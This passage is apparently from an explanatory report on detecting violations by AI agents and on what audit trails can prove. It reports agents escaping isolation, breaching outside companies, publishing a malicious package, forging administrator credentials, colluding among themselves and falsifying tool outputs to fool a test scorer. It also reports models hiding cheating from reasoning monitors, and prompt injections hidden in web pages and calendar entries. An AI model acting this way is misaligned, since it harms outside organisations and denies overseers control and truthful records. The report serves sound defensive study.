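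Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic said that additional monitoring of the tests had revealed the configuration error, so it found the error only after adding monitoring. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic acknowledged it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts. Two of the three breached organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

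The affected organisations could replace stolen credentials and repair their systems, but they couldn't undo the exposure of several hundred rows that one model had accessed in a company's database.

The incidents also give a rare real-world estimate of how often such violations occur. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them were involved in the three incidents. If the review missed none, that is about 1 run in 23,500. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have raised about 1,400 false alarms on the same runs.

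In one of the three incidents, monitoring by an outsider limited the harm. A Claude model had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, whereas the earliest incident took months to discover. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. The removal prevented more downloads but didn't contain the agent or undo what it had already done. PyPI was checking software packages rather than comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline, so its success doesn't show that behavioural monitoring would have worked as fast.

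In another of the incidents, the model stopped by itself, rather than because of a monitor, after concluding that the system it had entered was real and unrelated to the test.

These cases can't show how long detection usually takes. A company that stops an agent within seconds may have nothing to report, so slow detections are more likely to become public. The cases also leave out violations that nobody has detected.

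## How well detectors have performed on AI agents

Unlike disclosed incidents, controlled tests can show how many violations a detector misses, because researchers plant the violations themselves or label them afterwards.

Each published test has its own tasks, attacks and definition of an anomaly, so a detector that catches 96 per cent of anomalies in one test is not necessarily better than one that catches 76 per cent in another. A fair ranking requires running the detectors on the same data.

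### Rules learned from normal tool calls

TraceAegis, the structured baseline by Liu and colleagues, learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls from past runs. Its software splits each run into short chains that follow this order, and a language model summarises similar chains as one rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". A new run passes only if it consists of known chains and meets the conditions in their rules.

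Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs called tools in an unfamiliar order, and the other half followed a familiar order with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to a psychiatrist. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis detected 96.3 per cent of the abnormal clinic runs (289 of 300) and 93.3 per cent of the abnormal purchasing runs (280 of 300).

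The paper reports no false-alarm rate or confidence intervals, but its precision and accuracy figures fit a test with 300 normal runs per agent, which would make half of the test runs abnormal. On that assumption, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 normal clinic runs (3.3 per cent) and 21 normal purchasing runs (7 per cent). With a smaller language model, Gemma-3-27B, the clinic's false-alarm rate rises to 36 per cent by the same calculation.

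In the purchasing test, wrong content was harder to detect than wrong order. TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar order, whichever model it used. Of the 150 runs with a familiar order but wrong content, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma. In the clinic test, it was slightly better at detecting wrong content than wrong order with four of the five models. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 148 of the 150 runs with wrong content and 141 of the 150 with an unfamiliar order. Because the two tests had different results, it is unclear how easily TraceAegis would detect wrong content such as a payments agent making its usual calls but entering the wrong account number.

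The learned rules helped. Judging the same clinic runs without them, DeepSeek-V3 detected 77.7 per cent of the abnormal ones and, by the same calculation, raised about 15 false alarms instead of 10. In the purchasing test, the rules raised detection from 75.7 to 93.3 per cent but increased false alarms from about 12 to 21.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's own testers tampered with the agent's runs in a sandbox, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences (94.3 per cent). The 95 per cent interval is about 89 to 97.5 per cent if the sequences were independent, but they probably weren't, since the paper describes only two kinds of tampering (changing the order of steps and replacing a link with a script). This is still some of the better evidence for a learned baseline, because the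 agent does real work and people deliberately tried to disrupt it. The paper doesn't report how many of the agent's normal runs raised an alarm.

### A model trained to find the faulty step

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on examples of failure as well as normal runs. Its input is the full record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, which a gateway log usually lacks. The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, further trained to decide whether a run is anomalous and, if so, which step went wrong first. An operator who knows that step can return the agent to the point just before it instead of restarting the task.

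Labelled examples of real failures are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They took successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks, put an error into one step, and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the error had happened. This gave them 63,484 runs, exactly half of them anomalous, and they reserved 10 per cent of the total for testing.

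TrajAD had a detection rate of 82.5 per cent and a precision of 82.9 per cent, and it identified the faulty step in 53.75 per cent of cases. Without the extra training, the same model had a detection rate of 69.0 per cent and identified the faulty step in 5.5 per cent of cases. The paper reports neither a false-alarm rate nor confidence intervals. If the precision and detection rate both refer to anomalous runs, the false-alarm rate in a balanced test would be about 17 per cent.

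The detector's training carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though less well for finding the faulty step. A version trained without household tasks had a macro-F1 score of 83.1 per cent on them, compared with 83.8 per cent for a version trained with them. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over normal and anomalous runs.) Its success rate at finding the faulty step was 38.3 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for the version trained with household tasks.

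The researchers made the errors deliberately, and in many anomalous runs a language model wrote everything after the faulty step. The style of the text may therefore change at exactly the point the detector has to find, and TrajAD may have learned partly to recognise that change. Testing it on mistakes that agents made by themselves would show whether it had.

Many of the anomalies in TrajAD also aren't violations. They include cleaning the same object twice, taking a detour and carrying on after the task is finished. An operator would want to know about such waste, but a payments agent breaks no rule by checking a purchase order twice. And it may pay a fraudster without wasting any steps.

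### Monitoring several agents together

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) monitors groups of cooperating agents, in which one agent's error can spread to the next. It records all the agents' model calls and tool uses in one log, then applies autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it. They train only on normal logs, so they reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. One autoencoder handles figures such as duration and token counts, a second handles the content of the agents' text, and a third combines the two.

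The researchers produced over 2,000 normal logs for each application. Each test set contained 200 logs, half of them anomalous, and the researchers chose the alarm threshold on a separate set that was also half anomalous. The table shows results for the combined version with agents built on GPT-4o mini. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs with different random starting points.

| Cause of the anomaly | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
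|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in web pages | 94.2% ± 3.9 | 6.0% ± 4.1 |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 84.2% ± 3.8 | 23.8% ± 2.8 |
| Biased answers | 65.4% ± 1.5 | 32.6% ± 4.8 |
| Invented facts | 64.6% ± 3.0 | 11.6% ± 4.2 |
| False information planted in a database | 60.8% ± 9.7 | 65.4% ± 11.4 |

For the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged normal logs slightly more often than anomalous ones. The text-only version did better, with a detection rate of 71.2 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 28.2 per cent. To choose the right version, an operator would have to know which kind of failure to expect.

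Hidden instructions were easy to detect in this test because the planted pages made the agents follow one deceptive link after another, which leaves an obvious trace in a log. LogBERT, an existing method that learns the usual order of log entries, did about as well on the same data, with 97.0 per cent detection and 5.2 per cent false alarms. A hidden instruction that only changed an account number would leave the order of entries unchanged.

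The autoencoders had clear advantages over asking a language model to classify the logs. GPT-4o detected 96.6 per cent of the hidden-instruction attacks but also flagged 87.2 per cent of the normal logs. It took about 18 seconds per log, compared with 0.1 seconds for the combined autoencoder.

The standard deviations measure how much the results vary when the network is retrained, but not how much they would vary with a different sample of test logs. With only 100 normal logs, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent.

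### From a balanced test to 10,000 runs a day

In the hidden-instruction test by Solomon and colleagues, 94 per cent of the alarms were correct. Suppose a monitor for the payments agent achieved the same detection and false-alarm rates. With two violations among 10,000 daily runs, it would produce

$$2 \times 0.942 \approx 1.9 \text{ true alarms} \qquad 9{,}998 \times 0.06 \approx 600 \text{ false alarms}$$

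Only 0.3 per cent of the alarms would be correct, because violations are much rarer than in the test. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 50 hours a day. Given the confidence interval, the number of false alarms could range from about 220 to 1,260.

Solomon and colleagues add a second stage, in which a language model classifies each alarm and may dismiss it as harmless. This stage cut the false-alarm rate by about 60 per cent on average. With the same reduction, the payments operator would still get about 240 false alarms a day. Even if the second stage dismissed no correct alarms, at most 0.8 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

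In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, two stages of checking wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless tool calls. At that rate, the payments agent's 200,000 calls a day would produce about 800 false alarms. Anthropic was testing its own product on a different kind of work, so the result doesn't predict how accurate a payments monitor would be.

### Checking each call against the task

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026) compares behavioural history with another signal, whether a tool call fits the task the user requested.

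Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to write a plan called an intent graph. The plan lists the steps and their order, the tools each step may use, and any limits on those tools' inputs. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the plan in a few millionths of a second.

In one example, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to an event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an outsider, and the agent follows it. The software flags the email because the plan includes no tool for sending one. The hidden instruction can't change the plan because the plan was made before the agent read it.

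Shavit applied the check to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The agent used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The attacker succeeded in 300 of the 629 runs with a planted instruction. Shavit made most design choices using 21 tasks and tested the check on the other 76.

| On the 76 test tasks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with at least one flag |
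|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.7% (37.6–53.2) | None |
| Permitted tools only | 9.6% (5.9–13.5) | 16.2% (9.6–23.7) |
| Tools, inputs and order | 2.0% (0.7–3.6) | 40.4% (30.7–50.4) |
| Tools and inputs, with free reading of the user's own data | 4.3% (2.1–6.8) | 25.4% (16.7–34.2) |

The brackets show 95 per cent intervals. An attack counts as successful if the check lets its first harmful step through. If the check also had to catch harmless preliminary steps, such as a search of the user's email, the full version would let 3.3 per cent of attacks succeed.

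Most of the protection comes from the list of permitted tools. Enforcing the order of steps adds little protection and flags many harmless tasks, since agents often take steps in a different but acceptable order. The last version in the table is the best compromise, according to Shavit. It blocks a call in only 8.8 per cent of harmless tasks and sends the rest of its flags for review.

A second language model can do part of that review. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so text hidden in a document can't reach it directly. In the last version, it cleared 7 of 28 harmless flagged calls and none of 226 harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

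These results are the strongest evidence for detectors among the studies discussed here. Shavit counted false alarms as well as detections, kept the test tasks separate from the development tasks, and calculated intervals that allow for many runs sharing the same task. But the check succeeds because it has access to the user's request, and it uses no baseline of past behaviour.

### Takeover, drift and hijacking

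Shavit then tested whether behavioural history could improve detection. AgentDojo's runs are only three to five calls long, too short to reveal habits, so Shavit joined them into synthetic sessions. Each of twelve invented users had their own random mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and their own pace of work. A session contained 20 to 30 tasks and about 51 calls.

Each user had 24 normal sessions for training, 8 for validation and 20 for testing. There were also 20 test sessions per user for each of three attacks:

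- **Splice:** another person takes over between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through, so the remaining tasks come from the user with the most different mixture.
- **Drift:** after 40 per cent of the session, tasks from that other mixture gradually become more common.
- **Hijack:** one or two tasks come from runs with planted instructions, and only the malicious calls count as violations.

If every session was of average length, violations made up about 33 per cent of calls in the splice comparison, 24 per cent in the drift comparison and 4 per cent in the hijack comparison.

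The behavioural detector summarised the latest 20 calls as a list of numbers $\varphi$: how often each tool appeared, how varied the inputs were and how much time passed between calls. Its anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(\varphi) = \sqrt{(\varphi-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\varphi-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ contains the usual values, $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For a single number, the distance is essentially the count of standard deviations from the average. One version of the detector learned the usual values from the current session, the other from the same user's earlier sessions.

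The next table shows the share of violating calls that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per call. Random alarms at that rate would detect 5 per cent of them.

| Method | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the task | 5.3% (4.7–5.9) | 5.0% (4.3–5.7) | 76.2% (71.8–80.1) |
| History from the same session | 11.9% (10.0–13.6) | 14.9% (13.1–16.6) | 11.4% (8.5–14.2) |
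| History from earlier sessions | 24.2% (19.9–28.8) | 12.8% (8.8–16.1) | 7.2% (3.7–11.2) |
| Earlier sessions plus recent task-check scores | 19.5% (15.7–23.5) | 9.1% (6.0–12.1) | 12.1% (7.8–16.4) |

The task check was no better than chance against a splice or a drift. When someone takes over the account, the software writes plans for that person's requests, so the calls fit the plans. Behavioural history helped, but even the better version missed three-quarters of the calls after a splice. A takeover lasts for many calls, so the detector may well flag one of them. However, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per call, it would also raise an average of 2.5 false alarms in a normal session of 51 calls.

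Against hijacking, the order was reversed. The task check detected about three-quarters of the malicious calls, and behavioural history detected few.

Shavit added the recent task-check scores to the behavioural features, hoping that the combination would work better than either method alone. This reduced detection of splices by 4.7 percentage points and of drifts by 3.6. It increased detection of hijacks by 4.9 points, but the task check alone was still far better. The combination made no measurable difference to detection of the malicious calls that the task check had allowed (0.0 points, interval −3.0 to 0.0), though there were only 59 such calls, so a small benefit remains possible. A much cruder method, which kept a flag active for the next ten calls, improved detection of splices and drifts by 2 to 3 points.

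Session length also affected performance. In sessions of about 20 calls, the version that learned from the current session performed close to chance, because it started scoring only at the 20th call. The payments agent's runs are about that long, so its operator would need a baseline from earlier runs.

These sessions differ greatly from real workplace use. Each of the twelve simulated users is a random mixture of the same 40 tasks, and their habits overlap. Shavit acknowledges that real people might be easier to tell apart. Real people might also change their habits for innocent reasons that the simulation leaves out.

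### An agent and a script that behave alike

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied the related problem of how a company can find AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. An agent typically stays connected to a remote service while it runs commands, but so do many ordinary programs, such as software installation scripts.

They define a behavioural twin as a program with the same behaviour as an agent but a different identity. In their example, the agent and its twin run the same script, start the same command shell and connect in the same pattern, but the agent contacts a language model and the twin contacts an ordinary web service. If $\beta$ stands for all the behavioural features that a detector $f$ uses, then

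$$\beta(a) = \beta(b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\beta(a)) = f(\beta(b))$$

so the detector has to flag both programs or neither.

The test included 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, with five repeats on one workstation. Two behavioural rules flagged every twin. One looked for a script or similar program that had an encrypted connection and had started a command shell. The researchers' own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged no twins and detected every agent in most repeats.

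The twins' effect on the rules follows from how the researchers built them, and the test is too small to rank detectors, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They also accept that a better behavioural detector might use finer details, such as how a language model's reply arrives piece by piece. Identity-based detection also has gaps. For some providers, the detector could recognise a connection only for one to five minutes, while Windows still stored the service's name. It detected an intermittently running agent in about one in three scans.

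Canale and Soulis were looking for unknown agents, not violations by a known one, but the same logic applies to detecting unauthorised actions. Suppose the payments agent sends €40,000 to a new supplier with the finance director's approval, and on another day makes an identical payment without it. If the monitor doesn't record approvals, the two runs look the same to it, and no threshold can separate them. The operator needs a record of who approved what, and more data on the agent's behaviour can't replace it.

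### False alarms from system messages

Some false alarms have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents that compares each user message with two lists of example sentences, one describing good practice and the other describing mistakes the user has complained about before. The detector converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and raises an alert when a message is closer in meaning to the mistakes than to the good practice.

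In use, the detector also received messages that no user had written, because the software around the agent sends notices about finished tool calls, output from monitoring programs and reminders through the same channel as user messages. These contain technical words such as "timeout", which resemble some of the listed mistakes. Wang estimates that these messages caused about 80 per cent of the false alerts in the author's own sessions, and that a simple filter removed them.

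The estimate comes from one developer's sessions, and the detector scores requests rather than an agent's actions. But the remedy takes little effort and could make a big difference elsewhere. If 80 of the payments monitor's 100 daily false alarms had a single technical cause like this one, removing it would raise the share of correct alarms from 1.9 to about 9 per cent. The filter should check where a message came from, because if it only looks for typical wording, an attacker could imitate a system notice to avoid being scored.

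### Recorded runs and live runs

Shavit's attack figures come from replaying old recordings. The calculation assumes that an attack fails as soon as the check flags its harmful step, although a live agent might find another way to carry it out. The study also included a live test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, but the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs without any check, so there was nothing for the check to prevent. Twenty runs can't rule out a true rate as high as 14 per cent, but the 45.7 per cent rate in the recordings clearly comes from an older agent that was easier to mislead.

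Ray's reruns of 389 tasks with and without a gate show how much the difference between replay and live use can matter. The lighter gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. If that gate had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 40 per cent of the time. The stricter gate stopped 34 attacks, and 5 others succeeded only with it in place. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about two in a million. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be due to ordinary variation between the agent's runs rather than the gate, but the operator still has to deal with them.

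Ray's 23 judges all scored the same 132 instructions, so the comparison between them is fair. But only 35 of the instructions were attackers' goals, which is too few to identify a reliable judge. A judge that caught all 35 could still miss up to 8 per cent of similar violations, at 95 per cent confidence.

Choosing the best of many judges makes this worse. If all 23 had a true miss rate of 10 per cent and made their errors independently, there would still be a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them caught all 35 violations. The test also used isolated instructions, so a judge that does well on it may do worse on the transcript of a 20-call run.

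### Why tests flatter detectors

A balanced test set inflates precision and can also lead researchers to choose a threshold that suits the test but not the workplace. Solomon and colleagues chose theirs by the F1 score, which combines precision and detection. For the two bell curves used earlier, with compliant runs centred at 0 and violations at 4, the F1 score in a balanced test is highest at a threshold of about 2. At that threshold, the monitor would raise 227 false alarms a day for the payments agent. With one violation in 5,000 runs, maximising the F1 score would give a threshold of about 3.9, which produces one false alarm every two days but detects only 54 per cent of violations.

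Staged violations may contain clues that real ones lack. In the clinic test of TraceAegis, normal runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, compared with 3.4 for runs with an unfamiliar order and 6.6 for runs with the wrong content. A detector could do better than chance just by counting calls. Staged attackers also rarely adapt to the detector. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to fit the plan or to persuade the reviewing model, and a real attacker who knew about the check would try both.

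Repeating the same tasks makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose staff stage ten kinds of violation 50 times each, and the monitor catches every instance of nine kinds and none of the tenth. If the 500 runs are treated as independent, the detection rate is 90 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 87 to 92.5 per cent. But the test contains only ten different violations, and catching nine of ten gives an interval of about 56 to 99.7 per cent.

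Tuning a detector on its own test data is another common problem. Wang tested *Nautilus Compass* on 100 messages, half of which were mistakes, then added ten examples to the detector's list based on the messages it had misjudged. On the same 100 messages, the area under the ROC curve rose from 83.5 to 92.3 per cent. Wang describes the higher figure as contaminated. The abstract reports 83 per cent on separate messages from real sessions, but in the section about that test Wang writes that the results will follow later. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the final alert threshold.

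Even careful researchers make some choices after seeing the results. Shavit chose the simpler version of the task check for the session experiment after seeing how it performed on the test tasks, but disclosed this and reached the same conclusions with the full version.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by fixing the threshold and then running the detector silently on live work for a month. For the payments agent, that would provide about 300,000 runs with violations at their natural rate, enough to measure the alarm volume precisely. The detection rate would remain uncertain, because only about 60 of those runs would be violations and nobody would know which ones.

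## What audit trails can and cannot establish

When a monitor misses a violation, the company may learn of it weeks later from a supplier or an auditor. The company then has to work out what happened from its audit trail, the time-ordered record of the agent's actions. How much it can prove depends on which software wrote the record, who could have changed the record since, and what other records exist for comparison.

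### The record of one payment

Suppose the payments agent sends €4,500 to a supplier. A useful record of that payment has at least eight parts.

| Part | Example | What observes it | Could the agent write or alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 on 3 March | The gateway's clock | No |
| Agent and model version | Payments agent, release 12, and the exact model | The software that starts the agent, or the provider of a rented model | No |
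| Credential | The key's identifier, not the key itself | The gateway and the bank | Only by choosing among keys it holds |
| Instruction | "Pay the invoices due this week" | The system that starts the run | No, if that system stores it first |
| Context | Invoice text, memory, earlier steps | The software that assembles the model's input | Partly, because it wrote the memory and the earlier steps |
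| Tool arguments | Amount, account, reference | The gateway | It writes them, and the gateway copies what it sent |
| Result | "Transfer accepted" and a reference number | The gateway, with the bank's own record as a check | No, if the bank's reply reaches the gateway first |
| Approval | The finance director, at 13:40, for this amount and account | A separate approval system | No, unless the log relies on the agent's report |

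The last column assumes that the agent can't take over the machines these components run on. An agent that can run code may be able to do so.

The approval needs the most care. If the agent fills in an "approved by" field itself, it may copy a name from a fraudulent invoice. An approval that doesn't specify the amount and the account is also weak evidence, because the agent could attach it to a different payment. The whole record can be unreliable if the agent writes it. Sharif's draft standard requires a signature on every event but lets the surrounding software forward events that the agent signed itself. Such a signature proves only that the agent reported the payment.

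### A hash chain on three payments

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same number. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry $e_i$ and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the payment in euros, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0.

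| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 7 × 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 203 |
| 2 | €4,500 | 7 × 203 + 4,500 = 5,921 | 936 |
| 3 | €800 | 7 × 936 + 800 = 7,352 | 373 |

If a thief changes the second payment to €500, anyone who recalculates its hash gets 924 instead of the stored 936. If the thief also replaces 936 with 924, the third entry fails the check because its hash should now be 289 instead of 373. The thief has to replace every hash from the second entry onward to hide the edit.

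The chain doesn't prevent this kind of rewriting, since anyone can calculate the hash function. The rewritten hashes 203, 924 and 289 pass every check. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain. Only someone who has kept the original final hash, 373, can tell that either version is wrong.

(The toy function has a further weakness, which is that lowering a payment by exactly €997 leaves its hash unchanged. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.)

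### Keys and copies out of the intruder's reach

The operator can sign the latest hash with a secret key, so that an attacker without the key can't sign a rewritten chain. This fails if the key is stored on the same computer as the log. A signature also doesn't show whether recent entries have been deleted, because yesterday's signed hash is still valid today.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a computer that an intruder may later take over. The computer makes a new key for each entry by hashing the previous key, which it then erases. A separate trusted computer keeps the starting key and can recalculate all the others. An intruder who arrives at noon finds only the current key and can't work backwards to forge the morning's entries. However, the intruder can write anything from noon onwards, and Schneier and Kelsey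 acknowledge that no method can protect those later entries. The intruder can also delete recent entries that haven't yet left the machine.

Frequently copying an audit log's latest hash to an outside company limits how much of the log an intruder can rewrite undetected. If the payments gateway sends its latest hash and the number of entries every minute, an intruder can rewrite only about 140 tool calls without contradicting the outside record. The copied hash would reveal a change but couldn't restore the original text, so the operator also needs full copies of the log.

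Sometimes others distrust the company that keeps the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, 2009) describes a method that lets outside auditors collect signed hashes and later demand proof that an entry is still present and that the current log extends the earlier one. The hashes form a tree in which each hash covers the two below it, so a proof needs only one branch. For a log of 80 million events, which is about 400 days of the payments agent's tool calls, a simple chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a random event is present, while the tree needs 3 kilobytes. The auditors also have to compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest company could show each of them a different log.

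### Six claims about the payment

People often treat an intact log as proof of everything in it, but each of the following claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | An unbroken chain that matches a hash kept out of an intruder's reach |
| The record is complete | Unbroken sequence numbers, and a second record of the same events from another system |
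| The payment took place | The bank's statement or the supplier's receipt |
| This agent made it | A credential that only this run held, and no sign that anyone else used it |
| The agent had the reason it stated | Reruns in which the operator changes the supposed cause |
| No other violation occurred | A complete record, and a search that would have found other violations |

A hash chain preserves whatever software writes to it, including errors and falsified entries. If a faulty tool returns "transfer accepted" for a transfer that the bank refused, the false result is recorded and the chain remains valid. Checking the record against the bank's own statement would reveal the error.

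Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only if the event received a number, and a payment that bypasses the gateway never receives one. If the bank lists 10,003 transfers in a day and the log lists only 10,000, the company knows that three are missing from the log. But many actions leave no second record like the bank's. When an agent reads a confidential file through a route that nobody records, there may be nothing to compare the log with.

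A credential identifies a key but not the person or program that used it. If all 10,000 of a day's runs share one key, the bank's record can't show which run made a payment. A separate key for each run, which expires when the run ends, narrows the possibilities to that run or someone who copied its key. Even then, the agent may have made the payment because a fraudster planted an instruction in an invoice, which the company can discover only if it kept the run's context.

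The operator can claim that nothing else went wrong only if the record is complete and someone has measured how often the search detects violations. Finding no violations in a sample only puts an upper limit on how common they might be.

### Stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and operators can store that text. It may contain a plan that nobody would guess from the tool calls. But the model produces its reasoning in the same way as its other output, and the text may leave out whatever changed the decision.

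In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's stated reasoning would mention them. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and so had evidently been influenced by the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the experiment used multiple-choice questions rather than actions such as payments. Still, it shows that a plausible explanation can omit a known cause of the model's answer.

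Training can widen the gap between a model's recorded reasoning and its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

The payments agent might therefore write that it paid an invoice because the invoice matched the purchase order, even though it would have paid without a match. An investigator should treat the stated reason as a hypothesis to test.

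### Replaying a run and running it again

To replay a run, the operator feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results through the surrounding software again, without calling the model or the tools. If the software hasn't changed, it should go through the same steps. A replay can show whether the gate applied the spending cap correctly, or whether a new monitor would have flagged the run. It can't show that the recorded results were true, because it takes them as given.

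A rerun calls the model again with the same context, using simulated tools so that no money moves. Because agents are non-deterministic, this samples what the agent might have done. Suppose the log contains a payment to a fraudster, but the agent makes no such payment in 100 reruns. At 95 per cent confidence, the probability of the payment in each run could still be as high as 3 per cent. An agent that runs 10,000 times a day will take a 1-in-10,000 action about once a day, so the reruns don't rule out that it made the payment. If the agent paid the fraudster in all 100 reruns, the log entry would be easy to believe, but someone with a stolen key could still have made the original payment.

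Reruns are better suited to testing causes, because the operator can change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in 60 of 100 reruns with the original invoice, but in only 2 of 100 when the operator removes one sentence. If these shares are accurate, at most 2 of the 60 payments would have happened without the sentence, so it was necessary for at least 58 of them, or 97 per cent. This is far better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but it gives only a probability that the sentence was necessary for the payment in question. Reruns also require the complete context and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

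### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Agents built on the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

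Two longer reports followed on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR report is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free computing for the analysis and could remove non-public information from the text.

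The records support a detailed account of the main events. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI could link its own agents to it only by comparing records with Hugging Face. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's network. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and an OpenAI address.

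Shared credentials made it harder to work out which agent did what. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs used the same credential for the service that supplied them with software. Agents also obtained a signing key and issued themselves administrator credentials, so a valid signature didn't show that OpenAI had granted the access. An agent's actions also didn't always show who had directed them. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, METR found that the agent had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

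### Missing and false entries

METR checked whether its evidence was complete by comparing the message board with the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI took about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and looked for their authors, it found only a quarter of those authors in that set. Even if every transcript was intact, investigators relying on that set would have missed most of the activity.

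OpenAI then supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. It concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. Some of these agents' activity is also missing, partly because resets of their computing environment erased recent entries.

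Agents had also falsified some of the records by tampering with tool calls in at least 96 transcripts (about 7 per cent). They had interfered with the software that ran their commands, so a transcript could contain output that the command never produced. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain over these transcripts would have passed every check, because the output was already false when the software recorded it.

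The falsifications METR found were small and obvious. More skilful ones would have been harder to find, and METR's automated search missed several known cases. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the falsifications were meant to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people.

OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, unless the two reports refer to different logs or different kinds of tampering.

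The transcripts also did not record when each action happened. METR estimated these times from moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. To test the method, METR withheld about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The order of events therefore remains uncertain where an agent rarely checked the time.

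### Why the agents did it

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many already believed their own task was impossible.

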